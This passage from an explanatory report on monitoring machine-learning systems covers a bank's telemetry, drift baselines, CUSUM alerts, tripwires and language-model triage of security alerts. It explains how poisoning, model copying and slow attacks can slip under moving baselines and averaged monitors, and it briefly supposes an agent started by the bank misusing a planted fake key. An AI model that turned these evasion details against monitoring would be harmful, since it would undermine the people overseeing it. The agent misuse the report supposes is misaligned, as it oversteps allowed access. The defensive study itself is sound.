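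Other gaps lay between departments. Machine-learning teams often noticed strange results caused by a table or setting that another team managed. Four groups reported that they could not tell a serious failure from a harmless change because measurements were missing at these boundaries. One practitioner wanted data checks "at each interface, before going to the next". Poisoned data crosses the same boundaries on its way from a supplier to a training job.

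Two groups complained that adding more measurements produced many false positives. The financial-technology group responded by treating a change as important only if several measurements moved together, for example if more values of an input were missing and the predictions also shifted. A member said that this gave "a much cleaner signal", though the study has no figures for how many false alarms it removed. The method suits broken data feeds, which tend to disturb several measurements at once, but it could miss an attacker's change that disturbs only one.

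Almost all of this evidence concerns faults, and none of the incidents the groups described was an attack. Security was not a high priority in the survey of 91 practitioners either, receiving 8% of the choices for what respondents most wanted to monitor, compared with 12% for model performance. Only one person mentioned tracking model versions, but respondents had to write that answer in.

There is also little evidence that the available tools work. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues divided a production system into five layers, from data preparation to the business that uses the predictions, and found no source that covered all five. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation and only nine included an evaluation in live production.

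### Official recommendations

ETSI's European standard (2025) requires operators to log "system and user actions" to support compliance, incident investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities. It recommends, but does not require, analysing those logs for signs of attack. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on joint guidelines from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its US counterpart CISA, and on a British government code of practice.

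MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, is more specific about what to log. Its entry on telemetry logging, as reprinted by Prompt Risk DB, recommends logging the inputs and outputs of deployed models. For agents, it also recommends logging intermediate steps and decisions, data access, tool use, installation commands and the agent's identity. According to the entry, logging can also discourage attackers who want to stay unnoticed.

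OpenTelemetry provides a common format. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* represent each call to a model as a span (a timed step within a trace) named after the operation and the model. Its *Gen AI* page lists fields for an agent's name and unique identifier. If two suppliers use the same field names, an operator can search both sets of records with one query.

MITRE advises operators to log inputs and outputs, but recording this content is optional under OpenTelemetry's conventions, according to TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI traffic. Content is excluded by default because prompts and answers may be sensitive. A bank that installs the standard tools with their default settings will therefore have its agent's token counts and response times, but after an attack its investigators may have no copy of the instructions the attacker slipped in.

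The format is also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that the conventions remained in "Development" status in May 2026 and that every recent release had altered them. One release renamed the field that identifies the model's provider. A saved search that uses the old name will find nothing in newer records, and operators could easily mistake the empty result for a sign that nothing is wrong. They can avoid this by storing the version of the conventions with each record and testing their searches after every upgrade.

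Training receives much less attention than deployment. MITRE's entry concerns deployed models, and OpenTelemetry's conventions describe calls to models and agents. But ETSI requires developers to keep an audit trail covering the operation and life cycle of models, datasets and prompts. It also recommends logging changes to system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a language model. For public training data, it recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the time of collection, because people are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all".

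However, a web address and a time do not show what the page contained. ETSI requires hashes for model components that a developer shares with others, but not for training data. It does not mention gradient norms, the network connections of a training job or access to checkpoints. It does require an inventory of assets and their dependencies, which could include lineage, but it does not require the model version in each prediction record. A bank could therefore comply and still be unable to trace payment 83121 to version 14 of its model.

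NIST's report documents these shortcomings but sets no requirements. In it, Rao and colleagues draw on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. One participant complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The report lists fragmented logging across distributed systems as a barrier and describes the use of agent identifiers as not yet standardised or mature. Operators therefore still have to agree on shared identifiers themselves, including with the outside companies whose models and tools they use.

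## Telling an attack from ordinary change

With these records, the bank can compare today's payments, scores and training runs with a baseline recorded when the system was healthy. A departure from that baseline may be the first visible sign of an attack, but payments also change every week for reasons unrelated to attacks.

### Building a baseline

To build a baseline, engineers choose a quantity, a period when they believe the system was healthy, and a rule for how far later values may differ from those in that period. The bank's alert on blocked payments, with its usual range of 0.7% to 1.1%, could come from the same five minutes on each of the last eight Tuesdays. Using only Tuesdays keeps differences in shopping between days of the week out of the comparison. If the eight values average 0.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, two standard deviations either side give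 the range. With 10,000 payments and a true rate of 0.9%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 0.09 points, which accounts for nearly all of that spread.

Choosing a healthy period for the baseline is hard. A baseline from October contains no Christmas shopping, and one from before the bank signed up 50,000 students contains few small payments at night. When version 14 of the model replaces version 13, its scores are spread differently even on the same payments, so the old baseline for scores stops applying on the day engineers most want to know whether the new model is sound. The model also affects its own data, since fraudsters whose payments it blocks may move to another bank. If an attack was already under way during the chosen period, the baseline includes it as normal behaviour.

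A baseline can go out of date quickly. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, tested five anomaly detectors on recordings of normal operation and staged attacks at industrial test facilities. They set each detector's alarm threshold to flag 1% of the normal training data. On later recordings from a water-treatment plant, four of the five detectors flagged about 80% of the normal moments. The fifth flagged 1.3%, so the false alarms depended on the detector as well as on the plant.

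Many teams therefore use a moving baseline. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitoring system for search and recommendation services that compares each four-hourly run with the previous seven days. The system also compares those seven days with a 30-day baseline, to catch declines too slow to show up in a single run. A sudden drop of 1.5 points in the quality score triggers a warning, as does a slow decline of 1.0 point. A sudden rise of 2 points also triggers an alert, because in a stable system a jump in quality is more likely to come from faulty data than from real improvement.

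### Three measures of drift

A baseline for a single number needs only a range. To compare whole distributions, such as the amounts of all payments in a day, engineers use a measure of drift. Banks often use the population stability index (PSI). They sort the values into groups and compare each group's share in the baseline, p, with its share now, q:

PSI = sum over all groups of (q − p) × ln(q / p)

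Each term is zero or positive, because q − p and the logarithm always have the same sign. Suppose the bank sorts payments into three groups by amount.

| Amount | Baseline share p | Share now q | q − p | ln(q / p) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under €20 | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| €20 to €100 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Over €100 | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The products add up to a PSI of about 0.063. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the rule of thumb that a value under 0.1 is a very slight change and one over 0.2 is significant. For credit scoring, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives an upper threshold of 0.25. It also reports the criticism that such fixed thresholds don't account for the sample size or the number of groups. With ten groups and two samples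 of 100 payments, chance alone gives an average PSI of roughly 0.18, compared with about 0.00002 for two samples of a million.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic needs no groups. For every amount x, it takes the share of payments at or below x in each of the two samples, and reports the largest difference:

D = maximum over x of |F_now(x) − F_baseline(x)|

In the example, 50% of baseline payments were under €20 and 40% are now, so D is at least 0.10.

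Both of these measures treat one input at a time, and they can miss a change in how inputs combine, such as large payments moving from the afternoon to the night while the overall mix of amounts and hours stays the same. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the inputs together. It relies on a function k, called a kernel, that is close to 1 for two similar payments and close to 0 for two very different ones. With x and x′ drawn from the baseline, and y and y′ from the new payments:

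MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If the two sets come from the same distribution, payments are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero.

### A small attack beside a sales campaign

If an attacker controls 0.1% of the bank's traffic, about 2,900 payments a day, and makes all of them over €100, the share of payments over €100 rises from 20% to 20.08%. The PSI is 0.000004, far below the warning line. A big but harmless sales campaign that shifts the shares to 35, 30 and 35% gives a PSI of 0.137, which is more than 30,000 times as high and crosses the line.

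Changing the measure does not help much. If a fraction e of the payments comes from the attacker, D can rise by at most e, which is 0.001 here. Even if customers' habits had not changed, D between two days of 2.9 million payments each would exceed 0.0011 by chance about one time in 20. MMD² is proportional to the square of e, so it is a millionth of what it would be if every payment came from the attacker.

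These measures are better suited to detecting when a model receives data unlike its training data, which is what engineers mostly use them for. Even then, *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of toxic-content moderation systems, points out that a statistically detectable shift does not always make a system less safe.

### One shift with three possible causes

Larger attacks do move the index, but the bank then has to work out the cause. The same 40, 30 and 30% could result from Christmas shopping, from an update that converts foreign currency wrongly, or from somebody using a merchant's stolen credentials to send 720,000 invented payments a day in order to copy the model. December's fall in accuracy also fits all three. Statisticians call this an identification problem: more data of the same kind would not decide between the explanations, so the bank needs other kinds of evidence.

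| Check | Christmas shopping | Faulty currency conversion | Copying the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slicing by account | Most merchants have more large payments | Only merchants paid in one currency are affected | One merchant accounts for nearly all of the change |
| Timing | Builds up over weeks, as it did last year | Begins minutes after a software release | Matches no release or holiday |
| Lineage | Amounts took their usual path | All the odd amounts passed through the new converter | Requests came from one credential, used from a new address |
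| Independent signal | Settlements between banks rise too | Settlements show the correct, smaller amounts | No settlements match the payments |

Slicing, which means calculating the same statistic separately for each account, merchant or country, also helps detect the small attack. Suppose the attacker's 2,900 payments all carry a merchant code that normally appears 29 times a day. Even a PSI that gave this code its own group would be only 0.005, but the code's daily count would rise a hundredfold, when chance usually moves it by about five. Slicing works only if the attack is concentrated in some field that the bank records, and each extra slice adds another chance of a false alarm. The pattern across slices can also hint at the cause of a change. In one incident that Leest and colleagues recorded, every customer group shifted at once, which was an early hint of an internal fault.

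Timing is weaker evidence, because attacks and ordinary changes can overlap. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) warns that an attacker may inject false data during a genuine change, and that even a small amount can slow the model's adaptation to that change. A software release on the same morning as the anomaly is therefore a good reason to examine the release first, but it does not rule out an attack.

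The settlement records are the strongest evidence of the four because they come from outside the bank's scoring system. Two dashboards that read the same table will match even when the table is wrong, so a match doesn't show that the table is right.

True labels would settle some cases by showing whether the model's decisions have worsened, but they arrive late. The wait, which Solozobov (2026) calls a "blind period" in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, lasts days or weeks in card fraud. Banks also take time to check and release a new model, and Solozobov estimates that six months or more can pass between noticing a possible problem and confirming it.

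Some changes cannot be detected by any statistic calculated only from a model's inputs and scores. In fraud detection, the distribution of payment inputs, P(X), can stay the same while the probability of fraud given those inputs, P(Y|X), changes. For example, criminals might start making purchases that look just like those of honest customers. The model would then receive the same mix of inputs as before and give the same mix of scores. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) found in simulated data that changes in the target could reduce accuracy without altering the inputs.

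Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions from a public fraud dataset, adding artificial drift and withholding the labels for 30 to 180 days. A combination of indicators that needed no labels detected every change in the inputs but never detected a change in P(Y|X) alone. Because the drift was simulated, the perfect detection rate for input changes is weak evidence of how well the indicators would detect real attackers. The failure to detect changes in P(Y|X) alone follows from the mathematics and would occur with any data.

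### Experiments on contamination and harmless change

Another recent experiment comes closer to comparing attacks with benign drift. In *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, Asadi (2026) drew windows of up to 500 records from seven public datasets, including network intrusions, mammograms and handwritten digits. Some windows contained only normal records, some also contained a few anomalies, and others contained only normal records but in unusual proportions, as when a sales campaign changes the mix of ordinary payments. For each detector, Asadi calculated the AUC, the probability that a changed window scores higher than an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

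Asadi's detector learns clusters of normal behaviour, then reports the share of records in a window that fall outside all of them.

| Change in the window | AUC of MMD | AUC of Asadi's detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10% anomalies | 0.93 to 1.00 | 0.87 to 1.00 |
| 2% anomalies | 0.60 on average | 0.86 on average |
| Only normal records, in new proportions | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.01 to 0.47 on the three datasets that test this cleanly |

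MMD detected the harmless change almost perfectly but did little better than guessing when one record in 50 was anomalous, which is the opposite of what a security team needs. Ten unusual records hardly affect an average over 500, but a detector that examines each record separately can still detect them.

The second detector is not better in every case. Somebody copying a model could send a flood of requests that each look ordinary. This would change only the proportions, which Asadi's detector is designed to ignore. The evidence is also indirect. Most of the anomalies were unusual scans, digits or sensor readings that no attacker had made, and even the windows with 2% anomalies had 20 times the contamination of the bank's small attack. Asadi also didn't test whether any detector could tell if a change was malicious.

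In the 2026 study *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, panels of language models answer questions together, and adversarial behaviour begins partway through the data. The researchers measured how much each model's pattern of right and wrong answers changed between two labelled windows. Sampling noise alone produced a drift of 0.033 between two clean windows. When the adversarial part made up 10% of a window, the drift was 0.036, barely above the noise. It rose to 0.074 at 20% and 0.358 at 100%. This agrees with Asadi's result that a statistic averaged over a window misses a small attack, even though the researchers had the true labels, which the bank would still be waiting for.

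### Sommer and Paxson's argument

Network security went through this disappointment earlier. Researchers had spent years building systems that learned what normal traffic looked like and reported departures from it, but few organisations used them. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why machine learning had done so well in product recommendation and spam filtering and so poorly here. They argued that finding attacks is a different and harder kind of task, for five reasons:

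- Machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble earlier examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from both spam and honest mail, whereas an anomaly detector sees only normal traffic and has to treat everything else as suspect.
- Errors are expensive. A poor book recommendation costs almost nothing, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be disastrous.
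- An anomaly is not yet an attack. The operator needs to know what the report means, and the detector cannot explain it. Sommer and Paxson call this the semantic gap.
- Normal traffic varies enormously, even within one network and over short periods.
- Researchers lack realistic data for testing. The best-known public sets were already about ten years old, and Sommer and Paxson considered them unfit for further use.

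The premise that normal behaviour is varied fits machine-learning telemetry least well, at least during training. The bank's training job reads 36 files, runs for six hours and contacts two machines, and next month's job will do much the same, so a connection to a third machine is noticeable without statistical analysis. Jobs at research laboratories are less regular because people try new code every day. Users can type anything into a public language model, so the premise probably holds more strongly for these requests than it did for network traffic.

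The semantic gap remains, since a PSI of 0.063 has three possible causes. But the bank can narrow it by rerunning payments through an older model or retraining without the suspect records, as already described, while a network analyst usually has no equivalent tests.

The harm an error does depends on the task. Pausing a six-hour training job to check an alarm does little harm, but pausing a job that occupies thousands of processors for weeks, or blocking honest customers, does a great deal. The lack of attack examples is at least as serious as it was in 2010, because organisations have recorded many more network intrusions than poisoned models. Testing has improved little. Two of Asadi's seven datasets come from KDD Cup 99, one of the collections Sommer and Paxson rejected, and Naveed and colleagues found few monitoring tools that had been evaluated in live production.

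Sommer and Paxson recommended that designers narrow the scope by deciding which attack they want to find and why it should look different from normal activity. For the bank, an account that suddenly sends far more queries than any merchant of its size is a better target than an unspecified change in the payments.

### When the baseline moves with the attack

A moving baseline stays current because it is calculated from recent data, but if that data includes an attack, the attack becomes part of the baseline. Suppose the bank compares the share of payments over €100 with its average for the previous four weeks, and alerts at a difference of more than 1 percentage point. If the share rises by 0.2 points every week, it is always 0.5 points above that average, so the alert never fires, even though the share rises by 10.4 points in a year.

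A fixed reference triggers the alert in the sixth week. It would also do so if inflation had caused the rise, and the bank would again have to find the cause. *Q-TRACE* (2026) describes this trade-off in a system that watches for attacks on quantum key distribution, which uses light to exchange encryption keys. The system compares recent measurements with the preceding 48 time windows and with a fixed reference from when the equipment entered service. The moving comparison cancels out slow, ordinary drift but can miss an equally slow attack. The fixed comparison eventually catches such an attack, but it becomes less sensitive as ordinary drift accumulates.

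Shi and colleagues measured the effect of a long attack on a moving baseline. One recording from the water-treatment plant contains a ten-hour attack, and they recalculated the baseline every hour from a 12-hour window. For one detector, the AUC was 0.814 with the frozen baseline and 0.771 with the moving one, which had absorbed part of the attack. Pausing the updates whenever alarms were unusually frequent raised the AUC to 0.802, but this safeguard failed for another detector on the same plant.

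Across 15 combinations of detector and facility, the average AUC was 0.751 when the baseline never changed and 0.759 when it was always updated with pauses. It reached 0.809 when Shi and colleagues updated only the baselines that no longer fitted the recording as a whole. They chose which baselines to update after the recording was complete, which a live system cannot do. The rule also worked poorly in a further trial on short industrial batches, where updating helped in only 5 of 17 cases.

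*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) studied detectors that keep retraining on new data. It found that gradually poisoning this data to make a detector accept a large change set off an alert, either on the poisoned data itself or on a clean sample held back for checking.

The bank can hold back a sample in the same way. It could store 50,000 payments with confirmed labels where no training job can alter them, and run every new model version on them. Because these inputs never change, any difference between the scores of versions 13 and 14 must come from the model or the software around it, not from Christmas or inflation. The sample will not expose a backdoor if it doesn't contain the trigger. It also becomes less like current payments over time, so the bank has to add newer ones while keeping the old sample. Somebody outside the training team should approve the additions, because anyone who can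 replace the sample can change the standard used to judge new versions.

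## Alerts that fire before harm is done

Comparing against a baseline can show the bank that something has changed, but an alert prevents a loss only if it comes early enough. People who promise alerts "before an incident" may mean before an attacker gets in, before the attacker reaches a goal, or before anyone notices the damage.

### One alert for a stolen key

Suppose an engineer at the bank accidentally publishes an access key, a kind of password for programs, in a public code repository.

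| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | The engineer publishes the key |
| Monday, 14:00 | A thief logs in with it |
| Monday, 14:20 | Alert: the key is in use from an unfamiliar address |
| Tuesday, 02:10 | The thief copies the weights of model version 14 |
| Three weeks later | The bank notices that its fraud losses are rising |

The alert comes 20 minutes after the thief gets in, but nearly 12 hours before the theft and three weeks before anyone notices a loss. If the thief had wanted only a customer list and had downloaded it at 14:05, the alert would have come too late.

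The bank has fewer options as time passes. On Monday morning it could have cancelled the key before anyone used it, for example if it had been running a program that searches public code for its keys. At 14:20 it can still end the thief's session and prevent the theft of the weights. After the theft it can only replace the model and limit the losses.

The 14:20 alert came after the login but before the theft, so it fits Trend Micro's promise of alerts "before an incident occurs" only if the incident is the theft. NIST's glossary does not settle which meaning is right, because its entry for *indicator* covers signs that an attack is imminent, under way or already complete. To prevent harm, an alert can come after the attacker gets in but must come before they reach their goal.

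### The case for early alerts

The argument that records can give such warnings has four premises:

1. Harm has precursors, which are observable events that tend to come before it and that people can detect in time to prevent it.
2. The organisation records these events.
3. Somebody can tell them from normal activity at a bearable rate of false alarms.
4. Somebody can act on the alert in time, and will.

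An attack with several steps can produce warning signs before it does harm, even if there were none before the attack began. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, published in 2012, says that "most attacks do not have any identifiable or detectable precursors from the target's perspective". This is compatible with the claim that harm has precursors, because NIST used "precursor" for a sign that an incident may happen in the future, such as log entries left by a program that scans a server for weaknesses. It called a sign that an incident may already be happening an "indicator", and considered indicators "all too common". The unfamiliar address at 14:20 is an indicator because the thief is already inside, but it appears well before the theft.

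This reply fails for attacks with only one step, such as copying a small weights file with a stolen password, because no time passes between the first sign and the harm. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), which replaced the older guide, urges organisations to find incidents earlier but also notes that the signs may be more obvious later, when the damage may be much larger.

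Another objection is that engineers choose what to log based on attacks they already know, so the first sign of a new attack is the most likely to go unrecorded. But even a new attack usually involves familiar steps, such as logging in, reading files or opening a network connection, and a bank that records all of these will have some trace of it.

The records behind these alerts have to cover many systems and share identifiers. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested detectors in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with 35 linked log sources. The best of the main detection methods found 71% of attacks with no more than ten false alarms a day. On a real log from Los Alamos National Laboratory that contained only logins, Canale's methods detected the activity of authorised test attackers once within the same limit. The comparison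 does not isolate the effect of missing records, because a real network also differs from a simulated one in other ways.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even complete records may be of little use if nearly every alarm is false. Suppose the bank's systems record a million sessions a day, where a session is one login and everything done during it, and ten of them are malicious. A detector raises an alarm on 99% of the malicious sessions and 1% of the innocent ones. The share of its alerts that are real is:

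10 × 0.99 / (10 × 0.99 + 999,990 × 0.01) = 9.9 / 10,009.8 ≈ 0.1%

An analyst would have to go through about 10,000 false alerts a day to find the ten real ones. People tend to expect far better from a detector that is right 99% of the time because they overlook how rare attacks are. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy. The base rate is the share of sessions that are malicious.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through a similar case. A small network produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised false alarms on one in 100,000 benign records, 66% of its alarms would be real. If it raised false alarms on one in 1,000, only 2% would be real. The detection rate mattered much less, since catching only 70% of intrusions at the lower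 false-alarm rate reduced the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%.

The bank can reduce false alarms by requiring two signals before it alerts anyone, such as a login from a new country and a checkpoint read by an account that doesn't normally read checkpoints. If the signals are independent, an innocent session that sets off one has only a 1% chance of setting off the other.

| Rule | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
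|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | About 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two signals, independent | About 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Two signals, 5% of false alarms coincide | About 10 | 500 | 2% |
| Two signals, half of false alarms coincide | About 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

Different signals often share innocent causes. An employee on a trip to Singapore logs in from a new country and works at 3 a.m. by the bank's clock, so the trip sets off both alarms. The table shows how quickly such overlap cancels the benefit of requiring both signals. The bank should therefore choose signals with different innocent explanations and count how often they fire together in its own logs. Requiring both signals also means missing more attacks. If two independent detectors each catch 70% of attacks, both will fire on only 49%.

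A less rigid method adds up evidence. In one of Canale's systems, every person, device and program has a risk score r between 0 and 1, and a new signal of weight w raises it to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w). Two signals with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 produce a risk of 0.7, which is enough for an alert. The risk halves every six hours, and a signal counts for less if its rule fires often. Fixed patterns of known attacks detected 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When Canale ranked the patterns' alerts by score and allowed only 100 false alarms a day, the patterns detected 1%. The risk score detected 49% with no more than ten false alarms a day.

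The formula still counts two alarms with the same harmless cause as separate evidence, and it can't remove the base-rate problem. With ten times as many people and ten times as much traffic, a related system caught 32% of attacks instead of 62% at a limit of ten false alarms a day, because each attack had ten times as much ordinary activity around it. The best method's detection rate fell from 97% to 30% on ten types of attack that Canale wrote after tuning the rules.

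### Adding up small deviations

Some attacks cause a small but lasting change in a measurement. Suppose a merchant normally sends the bank 1,000 payments an hour, with a standard deviation of 100. In the third hour of the record below, a thief starts using the merchant's credentials to copy the fraud model, adding about 150 queries an hour. A common rule alerts only when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from the average, here above 1,300 or below 700, and no reading in the record goes that far.

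The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, adds up deviations over time. For each hour, it expresses the reading as a number of standard deviations from the average, z. It then subtracts a small allowance, the slack k, and adds the result to the running sum S. If the sum would fall below zero, it resets to zero:

S now = max(0, S before + z − k)

The bank gets an alert when S exceeds a threshold h. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the calculation runs as follows.

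| Hour | Payments | z | z − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,040 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 940 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1,160 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1,120 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 1,180 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 1,140 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 1,200 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 (alert) |

The slack pulls the sum back towards zero while the merchant behaves normally. The reset keeps the sum from falling below zero during a quiet week, which would hide a later rise. The alert fires six hours after the attack starts (the detection delay), by which time the thief has sent about 900 queries.

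The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of readings before an alert for these settings when a second sum is added to catch decreases.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma rule | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every alert is false) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

After a shift of one standard deviation, the sum grows by an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 at each step, so it takes about ten steps to reach 5. Each reading has a 2.28% chance of crossing the three-sigma limit, so the three-sigma rule takes an average of 1 / 0.0228 ≈ 44 readings to fire. The three-sigma rule is slightly faster for large, sudden shifts, so engineers often run both, according to the chapter.

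*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of lecture slides, explains that a slack of half the shift engineers want to catch gives the shortest average delay for that shift among all charts with the same average time between false alarms. The threshold then sets the trade-off between delay and false alarms. With a threshold of 5, each chart gives one false alarm every 465 hours on average, so a bank that watches 1,000 merchants this way would get about 52 a day. By a standard approximation, raising the threshold to 8 reduces the false alarms to two or three a day, but a thief who causes a one-deviation shift would go undetected for about 16 hours instead of 10.

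These figures assume that readings are independent and that engineers know the average and spread of healthy readings. Neither is quite true of payments, which peak at lunchtime and before Christmas, so the bank still needs a separate baseline for each hour and a fixed reference.

After an incident, the bank can make the detector more sensitive by starting the sum at half the threshold instead of zero. If the thief also has the merchant's new credentials, a shift of one standard deviation triggers an alert after about 6 hours instead of 10. The average time between false alarms falls only from 465 hours to 430.

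### Tripwires

The bank can plant tripwires that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch, such as a fake access key stored beside the training data, a fake model in the registry or an invented customer in the database that the disputes agent searches. Any use of one should raise an alarm, so the bank doesn't have to work out which behaviour is unusual. This also works if the intruder is an agent that the bank itself started, since that agent has no legitimate reason to use a fake key either.

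Tripwires largely avoid the base-rate problem because they almost never produce false alarms. Suppose only two of the ten malicious sessions a day touch the fake key, along with one innocent session a month. Each month the bank gets about 60 real alerts and one false one, so 98% of the alerts are real. The detector with 99% accuracy finds five times as many attacks, but only 0.1% of its alerts are real.

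Tripwires raise few false alarms only if they are placed carefully. A backup program that copies every file, or a new employee exploring the registry, can set off a badly placed one. Tripwires detect only intruders who touch them, so a lack of alerts does not prove that a system is clean. They can't detect poisoned payments that arrive through the normal feed, because the attacker never has to explore the bank's systems. The best place for a tripwire against weight theft is somewhere the thief is likely to reach before the weights. NIST's 2025 recommendations include such deception technology in the monitoring of staff activity and technology use, and advise investigators to check it for more information about an attacker's behaviour.

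### Severity levels and deadlines

The bank can stop an attack only if it detects and responds to it in less total time than the attacker needs. The thief with the stolen key needed 12 hours and 10 minutes after logging in, and the alert took 20 minutes, which left the bank 11 hours and 50 minutes to respond. If the thief copying the fraud model needs 5,000 queries and sends 150 an hour, the theft takes about 33 hours. An alert after six hours leaves about 27 hours to block the account.

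NIST recommends prioritizing incidents by scope, likely impact, urgency and available staff rather than handling them in the order they arrive. The bank could use these criteria to define severity levels, each with a deadline and a way of delivering the alert.

| Severity | Example | Delivery | Deadline and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Someone uses the fake key | Software suspends the session and pages the engineer on call | Confirm within 10 minutes |
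| High | A merchant's CUSUM alert, with queries from a new address | Page | Limit or block the account within an hour |
| Low | The population stability index for payment amounts passes 0.2 | Ticket | Find the cause by the next working day |

Paging means sending an alert to the phone of whoever is on duty, day or night. If that person does not respond by a set deadline, the software should page someone else. A ticket waits in a queue, so it suits problems that will not cause harm overnight.

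A small weights file can be copied in less than a second, so no deadline for an alert is short enough to stop the attack. The bank has to prevent the copy, for instance by requiring a second employee to approve every download from the registry.

NIST also suggests that organisations consider containing incidents automatically, for example by isolating a computer or stopping an infected program, while still letting staff choose the action. Automation removes most of the response time, but it acts on false alarms too. If the bank suspended every session flagged by the detector with 99% accuracy, it would interrupt 10,000 legitimate sessions a day. Automation makes more sense when the alert comes from a tripwire, which rarely fires by mistake, or when the action is easy to undo.

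*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a 2008 study, proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding to a signal, as a middle course between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Waiting gives the attacker more time, but the defender makes fewer mistakes if more evidence arrives during the wait.

### Alert fatigue

Staff may also stop taking alerts seriously, because after closing hundreds of false alarms in a row they have little reason to expect the next one to be real. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, 10,000 alerts take 833 hours, or the full working day of 104 analysts, and a smaller team would have to skip some. The roughly 110 alerts that remain after two independent signals would take one analyst about nine hours.

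Axelsson expected operators to ignore a detector whose alarms were mostly false. With no security experiments to cite, Axelsson relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. Figures from security teams are now available, though they vary widely. *CORTEX* (2025), a study of alert triage, cites research by AlAhmadi and colleagues with false-alarm rates close to 99%, as well as industry estimates of 40 to 45%. The lower estimates may leave out alerts in which a rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern but the activity was legitimate. *CORTEX* also cites the breach at the retailer Target as a case of overlooked warnings.

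Machine-learning teams report the same burden. In the 2025 survey of 91 practitioners by Naveed and colleagues, those who described their difficulties complained most often about the extra work of monitoring, including fatigue from false alarms. When asked how long it took to find and fix a problem in a live system, only 16% said less than a day, while 44% said one or two days and about 40% said from three days to more than a week. Most of these problems were faults, and a team might respond faster to an attack. At their usual pace, though, few of the teams would have stopped the thief with the stolen key.

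Part of the delay comes from incomplete alerts. Leest and colleagues note that engineers often have to match error messages by hand and contact other departments. An alert that includes the account, the model version and the latest software release saves some of this time.

None of these figures measures how many more attacks an analyst misses as false alarms increase. The link is plausible and widely reported, but its size is uncertain. Cases such as the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face show only that a warning is not enough by itself.

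### Triage by language models

Triage is the first check of an alert, after which an analyst closes it or passes it on for investigation. Companies now want language models to do this work, since a model can read every alert. Security analysts interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) considered models useful for repetitive alerts, especially with access to past cases. One analyst who had tried this found the models "often too generic" for customers' particular systems.

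Three tests from 2026 measured the results. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* gave models two small sets of labelled alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues) replayed four days of recorded company activity, including an attack, and let a model search the logs before deciding on each alert. Canale used the simulated company and let models close alerts from its detection systems.

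| Test | Model and method | False alerts closed | Real cases lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, 100 alerts | GPT-5 | 50 of 50 | 2 of 50 alerts |
| Same | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46 of 50 | 0 of 50 alerts |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, 35 alerts | GPT-5 | 30 of 30 | 1 of 5 alerts |
| Same | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 27 of 30 | 1 of 5 alerts |
| Tsegai and colleagues, 1,247 alerts | GPT-4.1, best of five common methods | Nearly all of 1,022 | 91 of 225 alerts |
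| Same | GPT-4.1, several agents that check each other | About 1,010 of 1,022 | 7 of 225 alerts |
| Canale, simulated company | Gemini 4, free to close any alert | About 90% | 12 of 39 detected attacks |
| Same, better detectors | Gemini 4, limited by fixed rules | About 67% | 0 of 127 detected attacks |

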